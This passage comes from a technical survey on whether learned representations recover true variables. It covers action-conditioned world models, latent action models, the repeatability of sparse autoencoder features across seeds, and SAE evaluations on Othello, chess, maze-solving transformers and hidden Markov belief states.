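| Both | −Δ((sᵢ′ − fᵢ)/σᵢ²) | −Δ(1/σᵢ²) | 2d |

When only the noise changes, the first entry is always the second multiplied by (sᵢ′ − fᵢ), so the two rows for each variable are proportional. The matrix must have rank 2d to be invertible, which is possible only if actions affect both the means and the noise.

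If the condition fails, recovery is no longer guaranteed, and whether it still happens depends on the case. If push and dim only shift the means, and the noise in p and b has the same variance, the noise in the blends u and v is also independent and has that variance. A Gaussian transition model then fits the blends as well as it fits the true variables. The sparse effects of push and dim could still separate p from b, but A-JEPA's theorem doesn't use them.

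Now suppose that a rough push raises the variance of the cup's noise from 1 to 2 and leaves the lamp's at 1. The noise in u and v now has a covariance of −0.5, which shows that they are blends, as in the example of the two rooms. Noise alone can therefore sometimes separate the variables even when the theorem's condition fails.

The synthetic experiments agree with the theory. The average correlation between learned and true variables rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell when Liu and colleagues let the actions change only the means or only the noise. It also fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as they hid more of the observed coordinates, because the theorem requires observations that determine the state.

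A-JEPA also scored higher than two other JEPA-style models in four visual control environments. The results for one of those models, PLDM, show that a decoder can recover the true state accurately even when a model's individual variables match the true ones poorly. A nonlinear decoder explained 98.9% of the variance in the true state from PLDM's embedding, but PLDM's individual variables had an average correlation of only 0.485 with the true ones.

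### When nobody recorded the actions

Most videos come without a log of actions. Latent action models try to infer the actions with two networks. The first takes two successive frames and produces a code for what happened between them, and the second predicts the later frame from the earlier one and this code. The code must be small, or the first network could copy the later frame into it.

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, gives conditions under which discrete codes match the true actions up to relabelling. The earlier frame and the action must fully determine the later frame, and small changes in the earlier frame must not cause jumps in the outcome. Different actions must always have different effects. The remaining two conditions concern when people take each action:

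- The states in which an action occurs must form one connected region. If people push the cup only near the two ends of the table, code 1 could mean "push" at one end and "dim" at the other.
- The regions for any two actions must overlap. If people push only when the cup is on the left and dim only when it is on the right, a single code could stand for both actions, since the cup's position already shows which one is coming.

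If the demonstrator is perfectly predictable, the same problem occurs everywhere, because the second network can infer the action from the earlier frame. The code then need not contain any information.

Lachapelle's theorem does not allow for outside disturbances, such as passers-by or a shaking camera. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyse these disturbances with a linear model, in which the change between frames is the sum of an action's effect and the disturbances. If both are uncorrelated with the earlier frame, training amounts to principal component analysis of the total change, so the code captures whatever varies most, regardless of its cause. For example, if a cup's movements have variance 1, a passer-by's have variance 4, and the two affect separate pixels, a one-number code will describe the passer-by's movements.

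Without disturbances, a code of the right size captures all the information about the actions. But principal component analysis recovers only the space spanned by the actions' effects, so each number in the code can still mix several controls, as each coordinate of a rotated state can mix several variables.

Experiments with deeper networks show the same weakness. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) added moving backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes to four simulated control tasks. A standard latent action model did poorly. Changes to its design made the codes eight times better by one measure, but the resulting policies improved much less. When the model used true action labels for about 2.5% of the data while learning the codes, the policies' performance improved by a factor of 4.2 on average, to almost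 half that of a policy trained on fully labelled data.

Nikulin and colleagues also found that forcing the codes to be discrete made them worse, whereas Lachapelle uses discreteness to explain why such codes often work. The settings differ, since Lachapelle's theorem assumes a finite set of actions and Nikulin's simulated robots had continuous controls.

These problems also affect tests of SAE features. A feature that changes along with an inferred action may be tracking the camera rather than the action. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, recommends checking that an inferred action predicts controllable effects and stays stable when the camera or background changes. Accurate reconstruction is only weak evidence that an inferred action meets either condition.

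Knowing who acted can partly replace a record of what they did. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a television that changes channel. From one viewer's recordings, nobody can tell whether the viewer is using a remote control or the television is faulty. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect it only through their actions, the difference must come from those actions.

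Schur's method looks for actions that explain all the viewers' recordings and have effects that are as similar as possible. He proves that this recovers the actions, up to their labels, if the viewers' habits are diverse enough. With only two actions, this means that in every situation one viewer must always choose the first action and another must always choose the second.

To see why, suppose that pressing the remote always changes the channel and nothing else does. One viewer presses it 20% of the time and another 80%. The method would infer that the first viewer always takes an action that changes the channel with probability 0.2, and that the second always takes a different action that changes it with probability 0.8. Both descriptions fit the recordings perfectly, but the wrong one makes the two actions more similar. With three or more actions, the viewers' habits can be less extreme.

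### Which variables cause the actions

Demonstrations with recorded actions also contain information about what the demonstrator was responding to. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which use one learned state both to predict the scene and to choose a robot's actions. If someone stacks two blocks on a tablecloth, the model needs information about everything in view to predict the scene, although the demonstrator responds only to the blocks and the gripper. A model can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still choose actions from variables that mix the blocks with the tablecloth.

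Cheng and colleagues limit how many learned variables the action part of the model may use. This constrains the number of causes of actions, whereas methods based on mechanism sparsity constrain the number of effects. The theorem requires that actions respond to their causes in sufficiently varied ways and that the learned model has no more dependencies than the true one. Under these conditions, the variables that the model uses for its actions contain all the information about the true causes and depend on nothing else, even if the tablecloth's position correlates with the blocks' positions.

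The theorem shows that the causes can be separated from the rest of the scene as a group. Within the group, one learned variable may still combine a block's position with the gripper's state. Cheng and colleagues call this the main limitation because a precise intervention would require the individual variables.

In a synthetic test, 4 of 20 variables caused the actions. The four learned variables that the model selected explained 99.6% of the variance in the true causes. They contained almost no information about the other 16 variables beyond what the true causes revealed. Setting the four learned variables to zero increased the error in the predicted actions about 55-fold, so the model was using them.

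The robot experiments are further from the theorem because the method selects pieces of the image, not learned variables, and the standard version keeps a second path from the whole image to the actions. On the four simulated kitchen tasks where it did best, the full model succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 60% when it could use only the selected pieces and 25% when it could use only an equal number of random ones. The selected pieces therefore contain much of the information these tasks require, but the test doesn't show whether the model represents a block's position separately from the gripper's state.

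## Do repeated trainings find the same features?

The theorems so far give conditions under which a method must arrive at one answer. SAEs trained on real networks seldom meet these conditions exactly, but a researcher can train an SAE twice and check whether both runs find the same features.

### The retraining test

Both runs use the same activations and settings, and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The atoms in each dictionary are in arbitrary order, so the researcher has to pair them across the two dictionaries before comparing them. This is usually done with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. A cosine of 1 means two atoms point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

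The dictionaries agree if their paired atoms have high cosine similarity. To compare the codes, the researcher feeds both SAEs the same input and divides the number of pairs active in both codes by the number active in at least one. If each code has 40 active atoms and they share 30, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6.

Some studies report the average cosine between dictionaries, and others report the share of feature pairs with a cosine above a threshold, usually 0.7. If 60% of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0.5, the average is 0.8 but the share is 60%.

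The cosine threshold of 0.7 is also lenient. Unrelated directions in a layer with hundreds of dimensions almost never reach it by chance, but it still allows an angle of about 46 degrees between matched atoms. Suppose one run has perpendicular atoms for the cup's position p and the lamp's brightness b, and the other has atoms for the blends u and v. Pairing p with u and b with v gives two cosines of 0.71. Both pairs pass, so the two dictionaries count as fully matching even though one separates the cup from the lamp and the other mixes them.

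### Thirty per cent or 0.80

The best-known result comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Two training runs of an SAE with 131,000 atoms on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two runs with about 33,000 atoms shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose matched features between runs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

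The share of unmatched atoms fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these atoms had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description classified examples as active or inactive with 87% accuracy. The atom's cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE might have concluded that the network had no such feature.

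Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful. They argue that high consistency between runs is attainable, and their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features. They want researchers to report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error, because when runs are inconsistent, researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch, and any account of a circuit depends on features that may change with the seed.

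Comparing an average with a share explains only part of the contrast. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, the average cosine was 0.72 for atoms whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average must be below 0.72.

The training recipes differ too. Song and colleagues tried many settings and reported the most consistent one, so 0.80 is their best result rather than a typical one. They also used half as many atoms as Paulo and Belrose, and a different part of the network. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows or as each code uses more atoms, and rises with longer training. Training length can't explain the gap, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as much text.

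The two studies even disagree about which kind of SAE is more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues got their best results on Pythia from TopK and a close variant of it. Song and colleagues attribute the L1 version's lower score to its many rarely active atoms. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also found L1 SAEs more repeatable on GPT-2, but its L1 SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. It is too early to say which kind is more repeatable.

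Repeated trainings find frequent features much more consistently than rare ones. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest atoms and 0.96 for the most frequent. A single figure for a whole dictionary is therefore a poor guide to any particular atom.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features passed a test like Paulo and Belrose's. With 50 million, 29% passed. This experiment varied the amount of data rather than the seed, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct well with far less data than its features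 need to stabilize.

### Similar atoms, different codes

Nelson and colleagues measured the dictionaries and the codes separately, as their definition of identifiability requires. They tested four versions of an SAE with 4,096 atoms and 40 per code:

- TopK is the standard version, which allows only positive weights.
- AbsTopK keeps the 40 largest weights of either sign, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite.
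- The third version, iSAE, adds a penalty on atoms that overlap when they are likely to be active together.
- The fourth, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

The synthetic data came from 4,096 known directions chosen at random.

| SAE | Pythia-160M, matched cosine | Pythia-160M, code overlap | Synthetic, matched cosine | Synthetic, code overlap |
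| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The TopK dictionaries on Pythia look about as consistent as those of Song and colleagues. But with an overlap of 0.398, two runs share only about 23 of the 40 atoms each uses for a typical activation. AbsTopK raises this to about 31. The atoms on which AbsTopK runs still disagree mostly have small weights, since the typical distance between two AbsTopK codes was only 21% of a code's length, compared with 49% for TopK.

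TopK scored poorly on synthetic data partly because of how the test was designed. The true weights were positive or negative equally often, but the TopK SAE could use only positive weights. It would have needed two opposite atoms for each of the 4,096 directions, and it had only 4,096 atoms in total.

The multistep encoder was almost perfectly repeatable on synthetic data, but it had the lowest scores of the four encoders on Pythia and on DINOv2, an image model. It also had the lowest reconstruction error on both. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main obstacle, with the more flexible encoder finding better solutions but a different one each time. The scores also fell, to 0.932 and 0.873, when the true directions in the synthetic data formed clusters. A nearly perfect result on independent random directions is therefore weak evidence about a real network, whose features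 are unlikely to be arranged that way.

Nelson and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was limiting the overlap by replacing the encoders' codes with codes from a slower search that adds one atom at a time. For AbsTopK on synthetic data, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good and the one-step encoder had used them poorly. On Pythia, the overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.398. There, the two trained encoders produced more similar codes than their dictionaries required, probably because they make similar approximations.

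### What the runs disagree about

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the second group, but 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of text.

The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To compensate for this lower activity, the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Deleting the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

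Individual unstable features differed between runs, but the directions they spanned in one run accounted well for the unstable features in another, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. For example, two runs could both find the plane of p and b but differ in which directions within it correspond to the cup and the lamp.

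Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen by building synthetic data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because codes there aren't unique. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, since its unstable atoms effectively filled about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism produces every unstable feature.

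### Larger dictionaries

The designer chooses the number of atoms, and changing it changes the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace atoms the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had been missing information.

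Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. It broke many of them into combinations of broader atoms, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a larger dictionary has a single atom for Einstein and a smaller one describes him with three, we can't tell from reconstruction error which description, if either, is the network's own. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, or using another method to look for basic units.

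*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two models that turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Their theory predicts this if true features exist and the SAE uses a suitable number of atoms per input. A small dictionary should then recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. This fits with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less, because the additional atoms would mostly be rare and rare atoms are the least repeatable.

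Features that had split could also recombine. In the smallest dictionary, one atom responded to nearly all text beginning with "a". With 2,048 atoms, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" responded to much of that text instead. In the largest dictionary, a general "a" atom was active again alongside the specific ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many atoms per input as the largest, so the split came mainly from too tight a limit on active atoms. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes larger SAEs will settle on stable units. But the 70% figure relies on the same threshold of 0.7, so some of the matched atoms may still be blends.

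### Can several dictionaries be right?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, disagreement between runs is no more of a problem than a choice between two coordinate systems. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if repeated runs find the same features.

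The pragmatic view is reasonable when an atom can be tested directly on the task. Someone who wants to find legal citations can check whether an atom detects them, and it doesn't matter if another run would have produced a different atom. But anyone who takes this view gives up the claim that the atom is a variable of the network.

Dictionaries can also differ without contradicting each other, so low repeatability doesn't prove that a given atom is wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, the SAE had 160 atoms for 80 true features. The learned atoms matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched atoms from other runs at only 0.77. Because there were more atoms than features, each run had several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs ended up with different ones.

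The dictionaries conflict when someone presents each as the one correct decomposition, because at most one of them can be. The measurements on Pythia and Llama rule out that claim for most current SAEs, though not for the features that appear in almost every run.

### Repeatable errors

Agreement between runs carries some information, because it can reveal failures that don't show up in the scores for automatic descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, even though many of the remaining features still got high scores for their descriptions.

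Song and colleagues go further and use agreement between runs as a proxy for agreement with the ground truth, because the two rose together in their synthetic tests. But the data in those tests were sparse linear mixtures, as the SAE assumes. When the data break that assumption, every run can make the same mistake. For instance, if p and b are spread evenly, well-trained SAEs would agree on both the atoms and the codes, but all would use the blends that the L1 penalty favours.

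A limit on the SAE's size can have the same effect. Peng and colleagues consider a general feature, "pet", and two specific ones, "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has only two atoms for all three, the best choice is one atom for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat", whatever the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries by pooling many runs and keeping the features that recurred most often, but this would also keep any blend that every run learned.

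Sharing a random seed can also bias SAEs toward the same features. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. An earlier study had reported good matches between the features of neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

Changing the training data is a harder test than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. In the tabletop example, if an atom blends the cup with the lamp only because the two happened to vary together in the first set of videos, training on a second set could separate them.

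## Tests on games, mazes and hidden Markov models with known states

For ordinary text, nobody has a list of the true variables to compare an SAE's atoms with, but a program can replay the moves of a board game and label each activation with what stands on every square. Researchers can then measure how closely an atom tracks a particular piece. They can also repeat the measurement on a network with random weights to see how much of the match comes from training.

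The labels describe the game, but the network may use other variables. If no atom matches a label, either the SAE missed that variable or the network never represented it. Linear probes help tell these cases apart, because a probe trained on the labels tests whether the activations contain the information.

### Othello and chess boards

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learns to predict legal moves from lists of moves. Its input doesn't include the board.

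SAEs did badly in an early test on such a model in 2024. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a disc of the player about to move, or hold an opponent's disc, which makes 192 possible board features. Linear probes detected 180 of these with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An SAE with 1,024 atoms had an equally good detector for only 9 of the 180, and all nine showed only whether a square was empty.

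The set-up was part of the problem, since training on earlier layers and giving the SAE separate encoder and decoder weights raised the count to 33. The network was also undertrained, and about 5% of the moves it predicted were illegal. The list of targets also lowered the count because it contained only single squares. One atom responded when five squares in a line, F2 to F6, all held white discs, and it counted as a failure even though its meaning is clear.

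Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned this kind of test into two standard scores. They trained more than 500 SAEs on an Othello model and as many on a chess model. Both scores use F1, which combines an atom's precision P (how often the property holds when the atom is active) with its recall R (how often the atom is active when the property holds):

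F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Coverage takes the best single atom for each property, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averages their F1 scores. Board reconstruction uses the atoms together. It keeps every atom that predicts some property with at least 95% precision, assumes that the property holds whenever any of its atoms is active, and computes the F1 of the resulting board. The best results were:

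| Game and score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that most of the information about a square is present but no single atom holds it. Suppose three atoms each activate on a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each atom has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5, but together the three identify the knight every time. A dictionary that split every property this way would have a coverage of 0.5 and a perfect reconstruction, which is close to the Othello result. Other patterns could produce the same numbers.

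Coverage scores also need careful interpretation. An atom that is always active gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a property that holds in a fraction p of positions, or 0.4 when p is a quarter, so a useless dictionary can still score well above zero. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points out that the evaluation code divides Othello coverage by 192 properties but scores only 128, because it leaves out empty squares, which limits coverage to 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same ceiling, the corrected figure is about 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above that ceiling and can't have been calculated the same way, so the SAEs may be closer to the probes than the table suggests.

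The new scores detected differences that the usual ones missed. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 atoms looked equally good on sparsity and effect on the model's predictions, but the larger ones matched the board better.

### Choosing the targets

Probing results in the survey by Lee and colleagues showed that OthelloGPT represents discs relative to the player about to move. An atom that responds perfectly to "my disc on this square" would look nearly useless if a researcher scored it against "white disc on this square" over a whole game, because about half of the discs it responds to would be black. Karvonen and colleagues found the same kind of relative features in chess, such as "my king is pinned". They avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" and "white" mean the same thing.

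For chess, Karvonen and colleagues also scored strategic properties, which they chose using their knowledge of the game and earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. Coverage of these properties varied widely. Some atoms detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and these would not count under a catalogue limited to single squares. The team acknowledges that its scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

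This may explain why *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about OthelloGPT. It rates SAEs above linear probes because SAEs reveal compositional features, while probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification. The probes in the table learned to classify single squares, so they had an advantage in that comparison.

One can also start from the atoms and look for a description of each. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained SAEs on a transformer for 6 × 6 Othello and wrote a list of yes-or-no facts about the game. Zhang then used a decision tree for each atom to predict from these facts when the atom would be active. The trees predicted 35.8% of the atoms in the first layer with an F1 above 0.99, but only 6.8% in the sixth.

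Despite the fall, the later atoms may still be meaningful, because the later layers of a network that predicts legal moves have less use for single squares than for combinations that make a move legal. Zhang compared the single trees with random forests, which combine many trees, and concluded that the list of facts was inadequate for 13–20% of the learned features. A single tree was good enough for more than 70%. Zhang also altered individual features in six experiments, two of them on SAE atoms, and concluded that the network uses these features to choose moves.

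Researchers still use labelled concepts to choose between SAEs. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studied a chess transformer that simulates players of different skill levels. It kept the version of each SAE that best matched 93 labelled concepts and used a separate set of concepts for its main analysis. The separate set was necessary because a score used to select an SAE is not independent evidence that the SAE works.

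### From board states to rules

A network could represent every square correctly without representing how a move changes the board. Cao and colleagues therefore looked at the rules, sorting illegal moves into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing a disc that traps none of the opponent's discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. OthelloGPT mostly follows the rules. Of 1,000 games they sampled from it, 885 contained no illegal move.

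Linear probes trained on labelled examples could tell legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. Cao and colleagues also wanted a detector that needed no examples of illegal moves, so they measured how far the activation moves from one turn to the next. If z_t is the activation at move t, the step length is

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

They compared the length of each step with the usual length at the same point in legal games, then compared the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. An illegal move tends to make the steps shorter than usual.

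The detector was tested on legal games in which only one move had been replaced with an illegal one. A comparison copy of each game had a legal replacement instead. On raw activations, the AUROC was about 0.68. The detector worked best for moves that trap nothing, at about 0.76, and was only slightly better than chance for moves onto occupied squares, at about 0.60.

They then measured the same steps in the codes of eight types of SAE, each with 8,192 atoms, of which about 184 to 260 were active. The gated SAE, which decides separately which atoms are active and how large their weights are, did best, raising the AUROC to about 0.75. Only some of the other types improved on the raw activations, so sparse coding alone doesn't explain the gain. Five of the SAEs were trained on raw activations and three on rescaled ones, which makes the cause of the gain harder to identify.

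The evidence is also only correlational, because Cao and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the network would then break a rule. The scores of legal and illegal moves still overlap considerably. The step length combines the changes in all the atoms, so rotating the codes would leave every step length the same, even though each new variable would blend many old ones. A good detector based on step length therefore doesn't show that any atom stands for a rule. The network may carry out the rules through its weights, as in Smith's example of the chess program and the knight's move.

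None of the eight SAE types used the order of the moves in its own training, as temporal SAEs do.

### Connections in a maze

SAEs did much better in a study of mazes. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find the path between two cells of a grid. The input text lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, then gives the start and target cells. They studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan learned how to encode each word's position in the text, while Terry used a fixed scheme called rotary encoding. Stan solved 96.6% of the mazes and Terry 94.3%.

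In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gather the two cells of a connection at the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations just after this layer and used decision trees to find the atoms that revealed each connection. In Terry, a single atom marked each connection almost perfectly. Stan had a two-part code, with one atom active for connections in general and another for the specific connection. This could explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed, since changing one probe direction would also disturb the general part.

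The maze suits an SAE unusually well. A 6 × 6 grid has 60 possible connections, and each semicolon follows just one of them, so the atom for a particular connection is almost always off and is rarely active together with the atom for another connection. This is close to the case in which Cui and colleagues proved that the true features are optimal. Othello squares are harder for an SAE because discs occupy many squares at once and each disc stays on the board for the rest of the game.

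Spies and colleagues then checked the atoms against the attention heads, which they had analysed without using the SAE. They compared the direction of what the heads write at a semicolon with the directions of the SAE's atoms. In Stan the two agreed very well, once they had allowed for the two-part code. They also replaced each head's output with its average over mazes that lacked a given connection, and the atom for that connection changed accordingly. Some of Stan's heads deal with alternate cells of the grid, like the black squares of a chessboard, and others with the cells in between, and the atoms depended on the heads in the same pattern. Two methods with different assumptions thus identified the same variables, which is stronger evidence than agreement between two SAEs.

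Editing the atoms changed the paths. To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its atom to a high value at every semicolon, and to remove one they set it to zero. If the network uses the atom, it should then solve the altered maze. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. They suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

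For Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. The removal result isn't evidence against the atoms, because Stan couldn't handle texts with more connections than those in its training data. The mazes in the removal test had one connection too many, so Stan failed on them even before the intervention. The successful additions are more surprising, since the same mazes written out as text would have been too long for Stan. The part of the network that finds paths could evidently handle an extra connection when it wasn't in the input text.

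However, a maze's connections stay fixed while the network solves it, so the experiment tests whether atoms match a map and whether the network uses them, but not whether they update correctly when something in the world changes.

### Belief states

In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each step also produces a visible symbol. The experimenter chooses all the probabilities, so the correct prediction is known exactly at every step.

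Suppose the cup is behind a screen, on the left, in the middle or on the right. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other places with probability 0.05. An unreliable sensor then reports the right place 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Nobody who has only the reports can be sure where the cup is. The best anyone can do is to keep a probability for each place, which is called a belief state, and to update it by Bayes' rule after each report z:

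b′ = bT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (sum of the entries of bT⁽ᶻ⁾)

Here b is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The matrix T⁽ᶻ⁾ holds the probability of moving from each place to each other place and then getting report z. If the belief starts with equal probabilities, the report "left" changes it to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the next report is "middle", the belief becomes about (0.375, 0.555, 0.07).

Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state and the centre represents complete ignorance. Four hidden states require a tetrahedron, and the general term for these shapes is a simplex. Each sequence of reports leads to one point, and for some processes the points form a fractal.

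In 2024, Shai and colleagues found this fractal in transformers trained to predict the symbols of a three-state process called Mess3. A linear map from the final activations recovered the triangle. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) explained how a one-layer transformer builds it. Bayes' rule updates the belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes the symbols in parallel, so the network instead starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, with older symbols counting for less. This produces a different fractal, which the rest of the layer turns into something close to the true one.

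The match is only approximate. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained small transformers on Mess3 for much longer than Shai and colleagues had. The error of a linear probe for the beliefs fell steadily for roughly the first 30 million steps. In the one run that continued to 100 million, the error then rose and seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size can't express the exact beliefs, so it may learn a close approximation instead. If so, the variable to look for in such a network is that approximation, rather than the ideal belief or the hidden state, which the observed tokens don't fully determine.

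### Looking for belief states with SAEs

Sparse coding has a particular difficulty with beliefs that lie on a simplex. If a network encodes the three probabilities along perpendicular unit directions, three atoms, one for each corner, can describe every belief exactly with an L1 norm of 1. But for the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a single atom that points straight at the activation needs a weight of only 1/√3, or about 0.58. Given enough atoms, the L1 penalty therefore favours atoms that each cover a region of the triangle over atoms for the three hidden states. The penalty favoured phases of the swing over position and velocity for the same reason.

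Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore looks for groups of atoms. His method sorts atoms into clusters whose directions share a low-dimensional space, then fits a simplex to each cluster's contribution to the activations. A point's coordinates in the simplex give the mixture of corners it represents.

Levinson first tried this on a small transformer that had learned five independent processes, three of them versions of Mess3. Each symbol combined the outputs of all five. The method found a separate cluster for each process, and on average the clusters explained 61% of the variance in the true belief states. With the best of the settings he tried, the figures for individual processes ranged from 31% to 89%. Single atoms covered different regions of the simplexes, as expected from the argument about the L1 penalty.

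He then applied the method to the language model Gemma 2 9B, using a public SAE with 16,384 atoms, and selected 13 clusters that looked like simplexes. Ordinary text has no known hidden states, so he needed an indirect test. A cluster's coordinates should predict the model's next word better than its best single atom does if the cluster encodes a true mixture, but may not if the atoms merely divide up one region of the activation space. Five of the 13 clusters passed at least one version of the test, while none of three clusters built from random groups of atoms passed.

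This is promising, but the test compares several coordinates with a single atom. A cluster that combines several unrelated distinctions could also pass, and Levinson thinks this may explain the strongest result. Steering the text by moving along the simplexes gave less convincing results, since the random clusters scored about as well as most of the real ones. The cluster with the best steering score seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, and it was the only one to do well in both the prediction and steering tests. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would require data sets with known answers.

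### Recovering the transition rule

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tests whether the states read from the activations follow the right transition rule, which most SAE studies don't test. He trained two-layer transformers on a process with four hidden states and six symbols. He kept the transition probabilities fixed but varied how much the symbols revealed about the hidden state. For example, the first state produced its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard one. All the transformers' predictions were close to the best possible.

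The method groups the activations into four clusters and uses labelled data to match each cluster with a hidden state. On new sequences, it counts the transitions between clusters to estimate the transition matrix. The error is the average KL divergence of the estimated rows from the true ones, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

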